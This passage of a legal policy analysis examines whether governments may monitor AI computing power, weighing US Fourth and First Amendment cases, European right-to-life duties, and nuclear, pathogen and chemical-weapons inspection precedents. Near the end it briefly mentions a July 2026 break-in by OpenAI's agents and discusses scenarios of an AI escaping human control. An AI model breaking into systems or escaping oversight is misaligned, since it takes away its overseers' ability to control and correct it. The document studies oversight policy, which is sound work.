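A legislature could also require administrative warrants, which would be easier to defend. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors need a warrant to enter an ordinary workplace against the owner's wishes. But they can get one without suspecting the owner, by showing that they chose the business under a neutral plan. An AI agency could draw up a similar plan, perhaps selecting a few of the largest training runs each year. Because such runs last for months, waiting a few days for a warrant would do little to hinder the agency.

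The opportunity for review in *Patel* would also help with records. While a provider contested a demand, the agency could order it to preserve the data, much as police may guard a hotel register until a judge decides.

### Digital records after *Chatrie*

All of this assumes that monitoring counts as a search. For decades, courts held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as the numbers they dial or the checks they write. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) for a week or more of phone location records. In its latest term, the Court considered whether to treat a few hours of such data differently, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

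In *Chatrie v. United States*, police looking for a bank robber obtained a warrant that made Google hand over location data for phones within 150 meters of the bank. They narrowed 19 users down to three names. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that this was a search, even though the data covered only two hours and Google held it. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and left room for searches without a warrant in an emergency.

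Justice Kagan's reasoning extends beyond location data. She compared the records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user reasonably regards as private even when they sit on Google's servers. People do not give up that privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do." A conversation with a chatbot seems to fit this description. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* lists police access to chatbot histories as one of two emerging issues. A company renting thousands of chips is further from the facts of the case. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, would ask instead whether the data is a person's own "papers or effects", according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). His approach might suit cloud customers well,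 because the large providers' terms leave customers in control of their data.

### Usage figures and encrypted content

Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), the fullest constitutional analysis of the subject, came out shortly before that ruling. She distinguishes objective usage figures, which the government can probably demand, from encrypted content, which it probably cannot. She does not discuss the exceptions for special needs or closely regulated industries, so her conclusions mostly concern whether monitoring is a search, not whether a hazard could justify one.

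Level 1 reports are permitted. Lu argues that customers have no protected privacy in chip-hours and payment details because providers record them for ordinary business purposes. *Carpenter* weakens this argument, since the phone companies in that case also had business reasons to keep the records the Court protected. A better reason, which also applies under EU law, is that chip-hours reveal little about anyone's private life. Foreigners living abroad have little or no Fourth Amendment protection, so challenges to the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which covered only foreign customers, would have come mainly from providers.

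Providers have rights in their own records, as the hotels did in *Patel*. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have made Airbnb and a competitor hand over data on their hosts every month. The judge objected to the bulk collection of business records without suspicion or a chance of prior review. But in 1974 the Supreme Court upheld federal rules that make banks report cash transactions above $10,000. A level 1 law with a high threshold and a way to contest demands would be more like the bank rules and would probably be upheld.

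Level 2 raises a First Amendment problem because the government's power to compel speech is limited. It can require a business to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information if the burden is reasonable and the harm it wants to prevent is "potentially real", not purely hypothetical. Lu thinks foreign hackers' use of American servers easily meets that test. But a provider gives an opinion when it decides whether a customer's model could serve malicious purposes, and courts would examine a duty to do so much more strictly. The 2024 proposal did not say how that decision would be made. A legislature could avoid much of this problem by having customers choose from a list of workload types and requiring providers only to pass on the answers.

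The first obstacle at level 3 is technical. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys and offer "confidential computing", which hides data from the provider even while the chips are processing it. A provider would have to rebuild its service to show inspectors data protected in these ways.

Lu argues that if a statute made providers search content they do not now examine, they would probably become agents of the government, and the Fourth Amendment would apply to them. But courts have allowed Google's voluntary scanning for known child abuse images, and its reporting of what it finds, because no law required the scanning. Appeals courts disagree about whether police may then open a file that a computer flagged but no employee had viewed, and about whether customers consent to searches by accepting a provider's terms of service.

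Lu also argues that an order to build a way around encryption would be compelled speech. Her argument is plausible but weaker than the Fourth Amendment objection, because courts protect computer code only when it expresses something, and they have not settled when it does. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock a gunman's phone, but found another way in before any court finally decided whether it could. *Chatrie* strengthened the Fourth Amendment objection, and Kagan's comparison with emails and documents in that case did not depend on encryption.

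Lu prefers technology that tells regulators only whether a customer has complied. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff of luggage is not a search, because it reveals only whether the bag contains illegal drugs. An automated check that reported only whether a training run had crossed a legal limit might not count as a search for the same reason. Congress would first have to make crossing the limit illegal, since the sniff cases rest on the idea that nobody has a legitimate interest in hiding contraband.

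## Does the state's duty to protect life strengthen the case for monitoring?

The state's duty to protect life strengthens the case for monitoring computing power, though mainly for the less intrusive kinds. This duty hardly exists in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution generally does not oblige the government to protect people from private violence. But Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, both forbids states to take life except in narrow circumstances and requires them to take steps to protect it, which lawyers call a positive obligation. A European government defending a monitoring law could therefore say that it was obliged to act as well as allowed to.

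The European Court of Human Rights has developed two versions of the duty to protect life. One requires authorities to protect people from particular attackers, and the other requires them to regulate dangerous activities.

### A real and immediate risk

In 1987 a London teacher named Paget-Lewis became fixated on a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The school told the police. Somebody repeatedly vandalized the family's home, and Paget-Lewis reportedly warned education officials that he might "do a sort of Hungerford", referring to a recent massacre in the English town of that name. In March 1988 he killed Ahmet's father and wounded Ahmet.

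In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that authorities breach Article 2 if they knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of identified people from someone else's crime, and failed to take reasonable measures within their powers. The case concerned Paul Paget-Lewis, a teacher who shot a pupil and killed the pupil's father. The family did not have to prove gross negligence, but they still lost their Article 2 claim. The earlier vandalism of their property was not life-threatening, no evidence linked Paget-Lewis to it, and a psychiatrist who saw him three times had found no mental illness.

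The family also complained that the police should have searched the teacher's home. The judges answered that officers had reasonably believed they lacked the suspicion the law required for a search, and that the police must respect other people's rights, including privacy, while they protect life. The duty in *Osman* therefore requires the state to use its existing powers but does not give it new ones.

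Later cases show that the duty can apply even when the authorities do not know the victims' names. *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017) concerned the siege of a school in Beslan, in which more than 330 people died. According to the European Court of Human Rights, Russian agencies had warned for weeks of an attack near the border between Ingushetia and North Ossetia. They expected terrorists to take hostages at a civilian site. In several later warnings they mentioned September 1, when every Russian school holds a ceremony, but they did not name a school.

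The court found the warnings specific enough. In the previous ten years separatists had seized a hospital, a maternity ward and a Moscow theater, so the authorities knew what such an attack would look like. Yet more than thirty armed men drove at least 35 kilometers to Beslan and met only one police officer, whom they disarmed. A single unarmed officer was guarding more than 1,000 people at the school. The court left the choice of tactics to Russia, but held that its precautions had to be capable of reducing the known risk. It had earlier rejected a similar complaint about the Moscow theater siege because nothing showed that the authorities had specific information in advance.

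A warning that a group planned to use an AI system against hospitals in one region next month would resemble the Beslan intelligence, even if nobody knew which hospitals it would attack, but a warning that such attacks will one day become possible would not. The court relied on the "magnitude, predictability and imminence" of the Beslan threat, and nothing in the judgment suggests that magnitude alone would have been enough.

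### Methane and mudslides

The duty to regulate dangerous activities applies before there is an attacker or an emergency. In Istanbul, people had built a slum beside a municipal rubbish tip. Experts reported in May 1991 that the tip had no means of preventing a methane explosion. The city council did not install a system to extract the gas, and it opposed a local mayor's attempt to close the site temporarily. The methane exploded in April 1993 and killed 39 people, according to *Oneryildiz v Turkey*, a short summary of the case.

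In its 2004 judgment the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. A state's rules for a dangerous activity must fit the level of danger and govern the activity's "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision." The state must also have procedures for finding faults and must tell people about the risks they face.

In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the court applied the duty to a natural hazard. Mudslides hit the town of Tyrnauz in 2000, after officials had failed to repair a protective dam or set up observation posts to warn residents. The court found a violation, although it accepted that states have wide discretion over how they spend money on such risks.

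Observation posts and the supervision that the court required in the Turkish case are both kinds of monitoring, but neither would have revealed anything about people's private lives. The posts would have been used to watch a mountain, and the supervisors would have inspected a rubbish tip that the city itself had authorized. There was also no dispute that methane can explode.

### Climate change and toxic waste

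More recent cases concern risks that affect whole populations over decades. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women argued that their government was doing too little about climate change. Studies had linked heatwaves to tens of thousands of premature deaths in Europe since 2000.

The European Court of Human Rights said that a "real" risk to life must be serious, genuine and "sufficiently ascertainable", and that an "imminent" one must be close to the applicant in place and time. It doubted that the Swiss failures met this threshold but left the question open. Instead, it found that Switzerland had violated Article 8, which protects private and family life and, by extension, health and well-being. The association could sue, but four individual women could not, because they had not shown that heatwaves threatened them severely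 enough.

The court went further on the right to life a year later. For decades, criminal groups, businesses and individuals had dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste in part of southern Italy. About 2.9 million people live there, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Prolonged inaction by Italian State on widespread dumping* (2025). In 1996, a parliamentary commission reported rising cancer rates, and studies in 2004 and 2005 found more cancer in places with illegal dumps. Italy argued that nobody had proved the waste caused any particular applicant's illness.

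The European Court of Human Rights rejected this defense in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*. The early studies had not shown a definite link, but they had raised credible concerns about a danger to life. Investigating the risk was one of the most important parts of the state's duty, so Italy could not use ignorance caused by its own inaction as an excuse. It should have found out where the contamination was and how bad it was, then acted on the results. The court also told Italy to adopt a comprehensive strategy and set up an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform (European Court of Human Rights, *Judgment concerning Italy*, 2025).

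Commentators regard the ruling as a change. Acconciamessa (2025), in *Corte europea e Terra dei fuochi*, describes a significant shift towards precaution and prevention. Heri (2025) points to the court's risk-based approach to causation. According to *The Case of Cannavacciuolo et al. (ECtHR)* (2025), the ruling was the first in which the court accepted that widespread and complex pollution posed a real and imminent risk to life under Article 2.

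This is the most useful precedent for a government that wants to monitor compute. If a state has credible indications that advanced AI could kill people, it should not be able to cite a lack of evidence when it never looked for any, and monitoring is partly a way to look for it.

The comparison is weaker on the hazard itself. Italy did not dispute that dioxins and heavy metals endanger life, the authorities had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s, and the applicants lived in the affected towns. It was uncertain how the waste had affected each of them. With AI, experts disagree about whether a catastrophe could happen at all, at least in scenarios where a system escapes human control.

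The duty to investigate has since appeared in another climate case, *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway*, decided in October 2025. The court said that a state must properly assess a potentially dangerous activity, using the best available science, before authorizing it. It found no violation, because Norway could still assess the climate effects of new oil fields before production began.

### Must states regulate AI?

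The UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees a separate treaty on civil and political rights, uses a looser test. Its General Comment 36 requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The comment also endorses precaution, though only for environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. The committee's general comments are influential but do not bind states.

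Druzin and colleagues rely on both bodies when they argue that states must act against the risk of extinction from AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it applies beyond the environment.
2. The right to life already obliges states to act against grave threats that remain uncertain.
3. AI is such a threat, because many experts take the risk of extinction seriously and nobody can rule it out.
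4. States must therefore regulate AI developers, including private ones, because the right to life does not bind companies directly.

**Lawyers still dispute whether precaution is a general principle of law.** Many environmental treaties include it. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as general law or as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea noted a trend towards making it customary law, but the scholar Arie Trouwborst confines it to the environment. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other rules on climate change, which is weaker than an independent duty to regulate a technology.

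Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that precaution may also permit action without requiring it. Even this weaker version would help a government that had already chosen to act. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a state may base its health policy on "a divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion". So, at least in a trade dispute, a government would not need most AI experts to agree with it.

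**Whether the threat is foreseeable enough depends on the scenario.** Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered the danger that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait islanders in 10 to 15 years. The committee found that Australia had violated other rights but not the right to life, partly because 10 to 15 years gave Australia time to protect the islanders. A government could likewise argue that it has time to protect people from an AI system that does not exist yet, unless it expected to have much less time than that.

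The European precedents for precaution also mostly follow harm that has already occurred. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the Strasbourg court relied on the precautionary principle when it faulted Romania for not seriously assessing the risks of a gold mine, but the mine had already spilled cyanide into local rivers. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), people living near a nuclear power station challenged the renewal of its license and lost because they had not shown a specific, grave and imminent danger to themselves. That case concerned their right to a court hearing, not the right to life, but it suggests how the court might treat a claim about a remote AI catastrophe.

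The duty would probably apply to AI roughly as follows:

| What the state knows | Closest case | What the duty would require |
|---|---|---|
| A named group is using an AI system to plan a murder | *Osman* | Reasonable use of existing police powers |
| An AI-assisted attack on some hospital in one region is likely next month | *Tagayeva* | Protection for the region's hospitals and a coordinated search for the attackers |
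| Tests show that a public model helps untrained people make a pathogen | *Cannavacciuolo* | An assessment of the danger, then regulation |
| Experts predict that a future system could escape control | None | Perhaps further research, but probably nothing a court would order |

**A duty to regulate does not necessarily include a duty to monitor.** Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to others. The best argument that regulation requires monitoring is practical, since a regulator cannot supervise a training run it does not know about. General Comment 36 also calls for "continuous supervision" of private bodies that could endanger life. But its examples, such as hospitals, transport companies and security companies, do work that obviously puts people at risk, and most cloud customers do not.

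The state also chooses how to protect life, as it does under the German duty. Instead of monitoring compute, it could license developers, require safety tests or make companies liable for damage. Druzin and colleagues would prefer developers to prove that their systems are safe before selling them, because developers are best placed to know the danger. They concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal from precaution in a 2010 dispute over pulp mills. A more modest rule could require developers to report their large training runs. That would give a regulator much of the same information as monitoring without involving other users of the same chips, such as film studios, but it would miss developers who did not report.

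### Protecting a child from an anonymous user

In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the duty to protect outweighed confidentiality. In 1999 an unknown person posted an advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, with a link to his picture and phone number. It said he was seeking an intimate relationship with a boy his age or older, and a man wrote to him proposing to meet. The police asked the internet provider who had posted the advertisement. The provider refused to say, and the Finnish courts held that they had no power to order disclosure for that type of offense.

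The Strasbourg court held that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life under Article 8. Internet users can expect confidentiality, but it must sometimes yield to the prevention of crime or the rights of others, and the legislature should have provided a way to reconcile these interests. A state that must be able to identify someone who exposes a child to abuse must surely also be able to identify someone preparing a mass killing, although the case did not concern the right to life.

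This supports a law that lets a court order a cloud provider to identify a customer. It gives much less support to automatic reports about every large customer, because the Finnish police were investigating a particular offense and wanted one person's identity. Ten years later, in *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation when police obtained the same kind of information without a court order, so the need to protect victims did not remove the need for safeguards.

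The limit is stricter for content. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a Telegram user challenged a law that required companies to store all communications and help the security services decrypt them. The court accepted that fighting terrorism was a legitimate aim, but held that the law was not necessary in a democratic society, partly because weakening encryption for a few suspects would expose everyone. Russia had a duty to protect people from terrorists, as the Beslan case shows, but that duty did not justify the law. Routine level 3 inspection of chatbot logs would face much the same objection.

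### How much weight does the duty add?

The state's duty to protect life confirms that monitoring has a legitimate aim, which hardly anyone would dispute. It is less clear whether the duty also counts at the balancing step, but *KlimaSeniorinnen* suggests that it can. The court said that climate protection should carry "considerable weight" against competing interests, and it gave states less freedom to decide whether to act than to decide how.

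But the court based that weight on the scientific evidence, the severity and irreversibility of the harm, its global reach, and governments' poor record of addressing it. It also relied on carbon neutrality commitments that the states had already accepted. An AI catastrophe could be at least as severe and irreversible, but the science is much less settled and no treaty sets a target for reducing the risk. Because the additional weight depends on evidence, it cannot make up for missing evidence.

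A court would also risk counting the same lives twice if it treated the state's legal duty to protect life as a separate reason for monitoring, because it already counts the lives that monitoring might save when it weighs them against privacy. In Alexy's weight formula, the duty might justify a higher abstract weight for life, but it would not make the evidence more reliable.

The duty to protect life means that declining to monitor, which would otherwise violate no one's rights, may itself be a violation if the danger is well enough established. A court should therefore hesitate before leaving the government with no effective way to investigate. That could decide a close case in favor of level 1, which helps a regulator find the largest training runs and intrudes little on customers' privacy. It would seldom justify level 3, because the main objections there are that milder measures might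 work and that inspectors would read strangers' private messages, and a stronger duty to protect life removes neither objection.

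## What justified intrusive controls on nuclear material and dangerous pathogens?

Governments already inspect nuclear plants, pathogen laboratories and chemical factories without having to suspect their operators of wrongdoing. Supporters of compute monitoring often treat these inspections as a model. When governments introduced the controls, nobody doubted that a nuclear bomb, plague or nerve gas could kill large numbers of people, but there was much less evidence that anyone would obtain the material in the way the controls were meant to prevent.

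### Counting nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to build nuclear weapons, gains access to civilian nuclear technology, and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The inspections follow a 1972 model agreement, INFCIRC/153, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). They are meant to detect in good time whether a state has moved a "significant quantity" of nuclear material out of peaceful use, and to deter states from trying.

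Nuclear safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. Plant operators record what arrives, what leaves and what they use up, and the state reports the totals to the IAEA. Inspectors then measure what is there. If the records list 500 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors measure 497, the other three kilograms are "material unaccounted for", which could result from measurement error or theft. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

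The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The detection goals below come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary, and the agency may relax them for a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
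|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days (metal) or 1–3 weeks (compounds) | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days (metal) or 1–3 weeks (compounds) | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors only have to measure a sample of the material. Suppose a store has 100 drums, each holding 0.8 kilograms of plutonium. A state that wanted 8 kilograms would have to empty ten of them. An inspector who opens 20 drums at random has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty drum, which the IAEA treats as a high probability of detection.

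The thresholds are open to criticism. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, points out that an advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines. He thinks a skilled designer could make a small bomb from about one kilogram of plutonium, an eighth of the official quantity. A month is also longer than a state needs to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, and diplomats would need more than a month to stop it.

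Measurement error is also a problem. A plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year handles about 800 kilograms of plutonium, and ordinary discrepancies of 0.5 to 1 percent amount to 4 to 8 kilograms. A state could therefore hide up to a bomb's worth of plutonium a year within the measurement error. Governments have tolerated these weaknesses for decades, partly because nobody disputes that plutonium can be used to make nuclear weapons.

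The 1972 agreement also limits how far inspectors may intrude. They may ask only for the minimum information they need, and on routine visits they may go only to agreed "strategic points" and look at the accounting records. A state can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises and show them to inspectors there. A reactor can receive at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year on average. For a plant that handles plutonium, the limit is 450 person-days or 30 times the square root of the number of kilograms, whichever is higher, so 400 kilograms allows 600 person-days.

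### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the treaty and had accepted these inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a secret weapons program that they had missed, although some of the work took place at inspected sites, in buildings next to the ones they visited. According to the IAEA's account of the 1991 inspections, the press had speculated for years about secret activities, but there was no hard information. The inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were correct, but had little means of finding out whether they were complete. They could request a special inspection elsewhere, but normally needed the state's agreement.

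The IAEA began reviewing the system in 1991, and its board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, every building at a nuclear site, its exports of specialized equipment and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can go anywhere on a site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already inspecting there. They can take dust, soil or water samples at any location they specify, because tiny particles can reveal secret enrichment. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to help them at a nearby location.

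This wider access has limits too. The IAEA must not check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It visits some places selectively and others only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. In the second case, it first gives the state a chance to explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. A state can also request managed access, which lets it protect trade secrets or information that would help somebody build a weapon, as long as inspectors can still establish that no undeclared nuclear work is going on.

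By the end of 2025, the protocol was in force in 144 states. Another twelve, including Iran in 2003, had signed it but not brought it into force. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only at selected facilities under voluntary agreements. Two of these states, the United States and China, have most of the leading AI developers, so neither of the main AI powers has ever accepted for its own nuclear industry the comprehensive inspections that some people propose for AI.

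### Plague by mail order

In May 1995, an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. He had trained in microbiology and had ties to Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes how Harris used a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory, then phoned to complain about the slow delivery. What he said about his planned experiments made the staff suspicious. Police found the vials unopened in the glove compartment of his car. No law prohibited him from buying plague bacteria, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

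Congress responded in 1996 with a law that led to a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. From April 1997, laboratories had to register before sending or receiving these agents, but not if they only kept existing stocks. In the fall of 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores, which infected 22 people and killed five of them. The FBI asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) which laboratories had the strain used in the attacks. The CDC's list of laboratories was probably incomplete, because it covered only those that had transferred the bacteria since 1997.

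Congress closed this gap in 2001 and 2002. Laboratories must now register to possess a select agent, and everyone who works with one must pass an FBI check. The law bars, among others, people under indictment for or convicted of serious crimes, unlawful drug users, anyone ever committed to a mental institution, and most citizens of countries that the US government says support terrorism. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. According to the Federal Select Agent Program (2025), the rules cover 63 agents and toxins, and 230 organizations were registered in 2024. Since 2012, the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, have been subject to stricter rules.

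The rules work better against a case like Harris's than against the 2001 anthrax letters. Checking that a customer really is a laboratory would have stopped him, and a cloud provider that verifies its customers does something similar. But *Infectious bacteria as biological warfare agents* notes that the anthrax attack was probably committed by an insider. The FBI concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, an Army anthrax researcher who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Registering his laboratory would not have kept the bacteria from him, and a search of criminal records might not have either.

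The program has recorded no confirmed theft from a registered laboratory since 2003, but nobody knows how many thefts would have occurred without the rules.

The rules are still changing, mostly in small ways. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* took effect on January 16, 2025, and kept the bacteria that make botulinum toxin in Tier 1. The program said it was still working on further biosafety and security requirements. A January 2024 proposal in the Federal Register (2024) had included checks on high-containment laboratories and a new requirement for restricted experiments. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make pathogens more harmful, until a new policy was ready. That order works through research grants rather than the select-agent law. Learn Laws' *Centers for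 Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026) describes a CDC proposal of September 8, 2026 for a standard form to report the discovery of unregistered select agents.

### What the pathogen rules cost

Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported an early official estimate that the post-2001 rules would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each one between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. But Morse counted just over 400 registered facilities at the end of 2012, and the system had 230 organizations in 2024. Some laboratories may have given up the work because of the burden, but the government has also removed agents from the list.

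Berger (2018) separates the time and money that laboratories spend on compliance from what they lose as a result, such as abandoned projects and fewer chances to train scientists. These losses could weaken the country's defenses against the very diseases the rules cover.

Morse reports a 2010 study by Dias and colleagues that tried to measure the research lost because of the rules. They compared how many papers US scientists published per million dollars of funding before and after the rules took effect. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules do not cover.

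| Research subject | Papers per $1 million, before | After | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the uncovered bacterium also became more expensive. Dividing by that increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. These figures probably still overstate the rules' effect, and Morse cautions against attributing the whole rise to them. Biodefense funding grew enormously after 2001, and money spent on new secure laboratories produces few papers at first. The total number of papers and researchers in the field increased. The study is still good evidence that controls can raise costs for legitimate researchers, and compute monitoring could have a similar effect if it delayed AI safety research.

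### Warrants for chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 raised the constitutional problem most directly, because it allows international inspectors into private American factories. Poison gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and an Iraqi gas attack had killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988. Many of the chemicals the treaty covers also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas, so inspectors have to visit companies that have done nothing wrong.

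Congress dealt with the Fourth Amendment in a 1998 statute that implements the convention. The government must first ask the owner's permission, and the owner may refuse for any reason or none. What happens next depends on the kind of inspection:

- **For a routine inspection**, the government asks a magistrate judge for an administrative warrant. It has to show that the convention covers the plant and explain how the inspectors selected it, but it does not need any suspicion of the owner.
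- **For a challenge inspection**, in which another country accuses the United States of cheating at a particular place, the government needs a warrant based on probable cause.

The routine warrant follows *Marshall v. Barlow's*, the 1978 case on workplace safety inspections. The challenge warrant is harder to get, which makes sense because a challenge inspection could happen almost anywhere, not just at plants that have declared what they make. Congress used a similar system in 2006 for inspections under the Additional Protocol.

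The 1998 statute also requires an FBI agent to accompany every inspection team. It bars employees of the environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining, so a company need not fear that a treaty inspection will turn into a search for other violations. The president may refuse a request to inspect any facility on national security grounds. Critics said this would encourage other countries to do the same.

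The same arrangement could work for AI up to a point, with administrative warrants for inspecting the largest training runs and probable cause required for searches elsewhere. Managed access would be harder to carry over. The convention lets a company remove papers, cover equipment and log off its computers before inspectors walk through, but the purpose of a level 3 inspection would be to read what is on those computers.

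### How AI compute compares

| | Nuclear material | Pathogens | Chemical weapons | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Had the harm happened?** | Yes, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Yes, in epidemics and a small attack | Yes, in several wars | Smaller incidents only |
| **Was the mechanism known?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, and less for loss of control |
| **Is there a scarce physical input?** | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, for training large models |
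| **Did those inspected consent?** | States did, by treaty | Laboratories accept the rules in order to hold the agents | States did, and owners can insist on a warrant | No equivalent treaty |

Computing power most resembles nuclear material in its scarcity. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and large clusters of them are hard to hide. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s draw up to 7 megawatts for the chips alone. Cochran quotes the nuclear expert Marvin Miller's estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year would probably need less than 100 kilowatts and about 500 square meters of floor. A big AI cluster should therefore be easier to find than a secret enrichment plant, unless its owner spreads the chips over many buildings.

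An agency could also adapt detection goals to computing. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and busy 40 percent of the time, would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster a tenth of that size would need about 290 days. Monthly reports might therefore be too slow to catch a run of 10^26 operations on the larger cluster before it finished, while quarterly reports would be enough for the smaller one.

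The analogy is much weaker once a model has been trained. Plutonium is hard to make and nobody can copy it, which is why counting it works. A trained model is a file, and a thief could copy it without taking anything from the owner's inventory. In that respect a model is more like a pathogen, which multiplies once somebody has it. Many select agents also occur in nature, so a trained microbiologist might isolate one without buying it. Synthesis is another way around the controls. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that the select-agent rules cover only whole genomes, not shorter dangerous sequences.

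A compute threshold is also less closely linked to harm than a quantity of plutonium. By Cochran's figures, a low-skilled bomb-maker needs about 6 kilograms of plutonium for a 20-kiloton bomb, and a highly skilled one needs 3. Physics limits how far skill can reduce that amount, but the compute needed to reach a given AI capability keeps falling as algorithms improve, and nobody knows where the decline will stop.

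The largest difference between AI and these precedents is that AI has not caused a catastrophe, which is usually the first objection critics of the analogy raise. But the earlier controls were justified before anyone was known to have caused a catastrophe in the way they were meant to prevent. In 1972, no state was known to have made a bomb from material under IAEA safeguards. The negotiators knew what a bomb would do and inferred that somebody might try to obtain one that way. Similarly, plague had killed millions of people, but Harris had not killed anyone. A government could make the same kind of argument about AI and biological weapons, because the disease is familiar and only the amount of help AI gives is uncertain. It could not make that argument about a permanent loss of control, because neither the final harm nor the way it would happen has a precedent.

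Consent is harder to compare because different people give it. A state that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty got something in return, and a laboratory that does not want inspectors can stop working with anthrax. A cloud customer could likewise agree to reports when renting chips, but this consent would be weak if every large provider had to impose the same terms. The people whose messages appear in training data or chatbot logs would not have agreed at all. Nuclear and chemical inspections seldom raise this problem because the materials themselves contain no private messages.

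### If there is no second try

Governments introduced or tightened controls on all three kinds of material after something had gone wrong. Routine accounting for nuclear material began decades after Hiroshima, and inspectors gained wider access six years after the discoveries in Iraq. The first select-agent law followed a failed purchase, and stricter ones followed the anthrax letters. Learning from such events is reasonable when a society can survive them. But if an AI catastrophe could kill most people or leave a system permanently beyond human control, a legislature that waited for one would be unable to correct its mistake.

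Governments tightened these controls after events that fell short of a catastrophe, because each one revealed a gap that could have allowed something much worse. Harris hurt nobody, Iraq never completed a bomb, and the anthrax letters killed five people. A legislature could respond in the same way to a lesser AI incident, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. But some scenarios may come without a useful warning. If an AI system escaped for good on its first serious attempt, there would be no near miss to study.

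Having no second chance to prevent a catastrophe is a good reason to look for evidence early and to accept incomplete evidence. It cannot replace evidence, because people can say the same of any imagined catastrophe, including the black holes in the collider case. It also gives some support to keeping basic records before anything happens. In 2001, the FBI could not reconstruct which laboratories had held anthrax because the law had not required them to report it, and investigators trying to learn who had trained a dangerous model could face the same problem. That argument supports a register of large users of computing power more than it supports reading their data.

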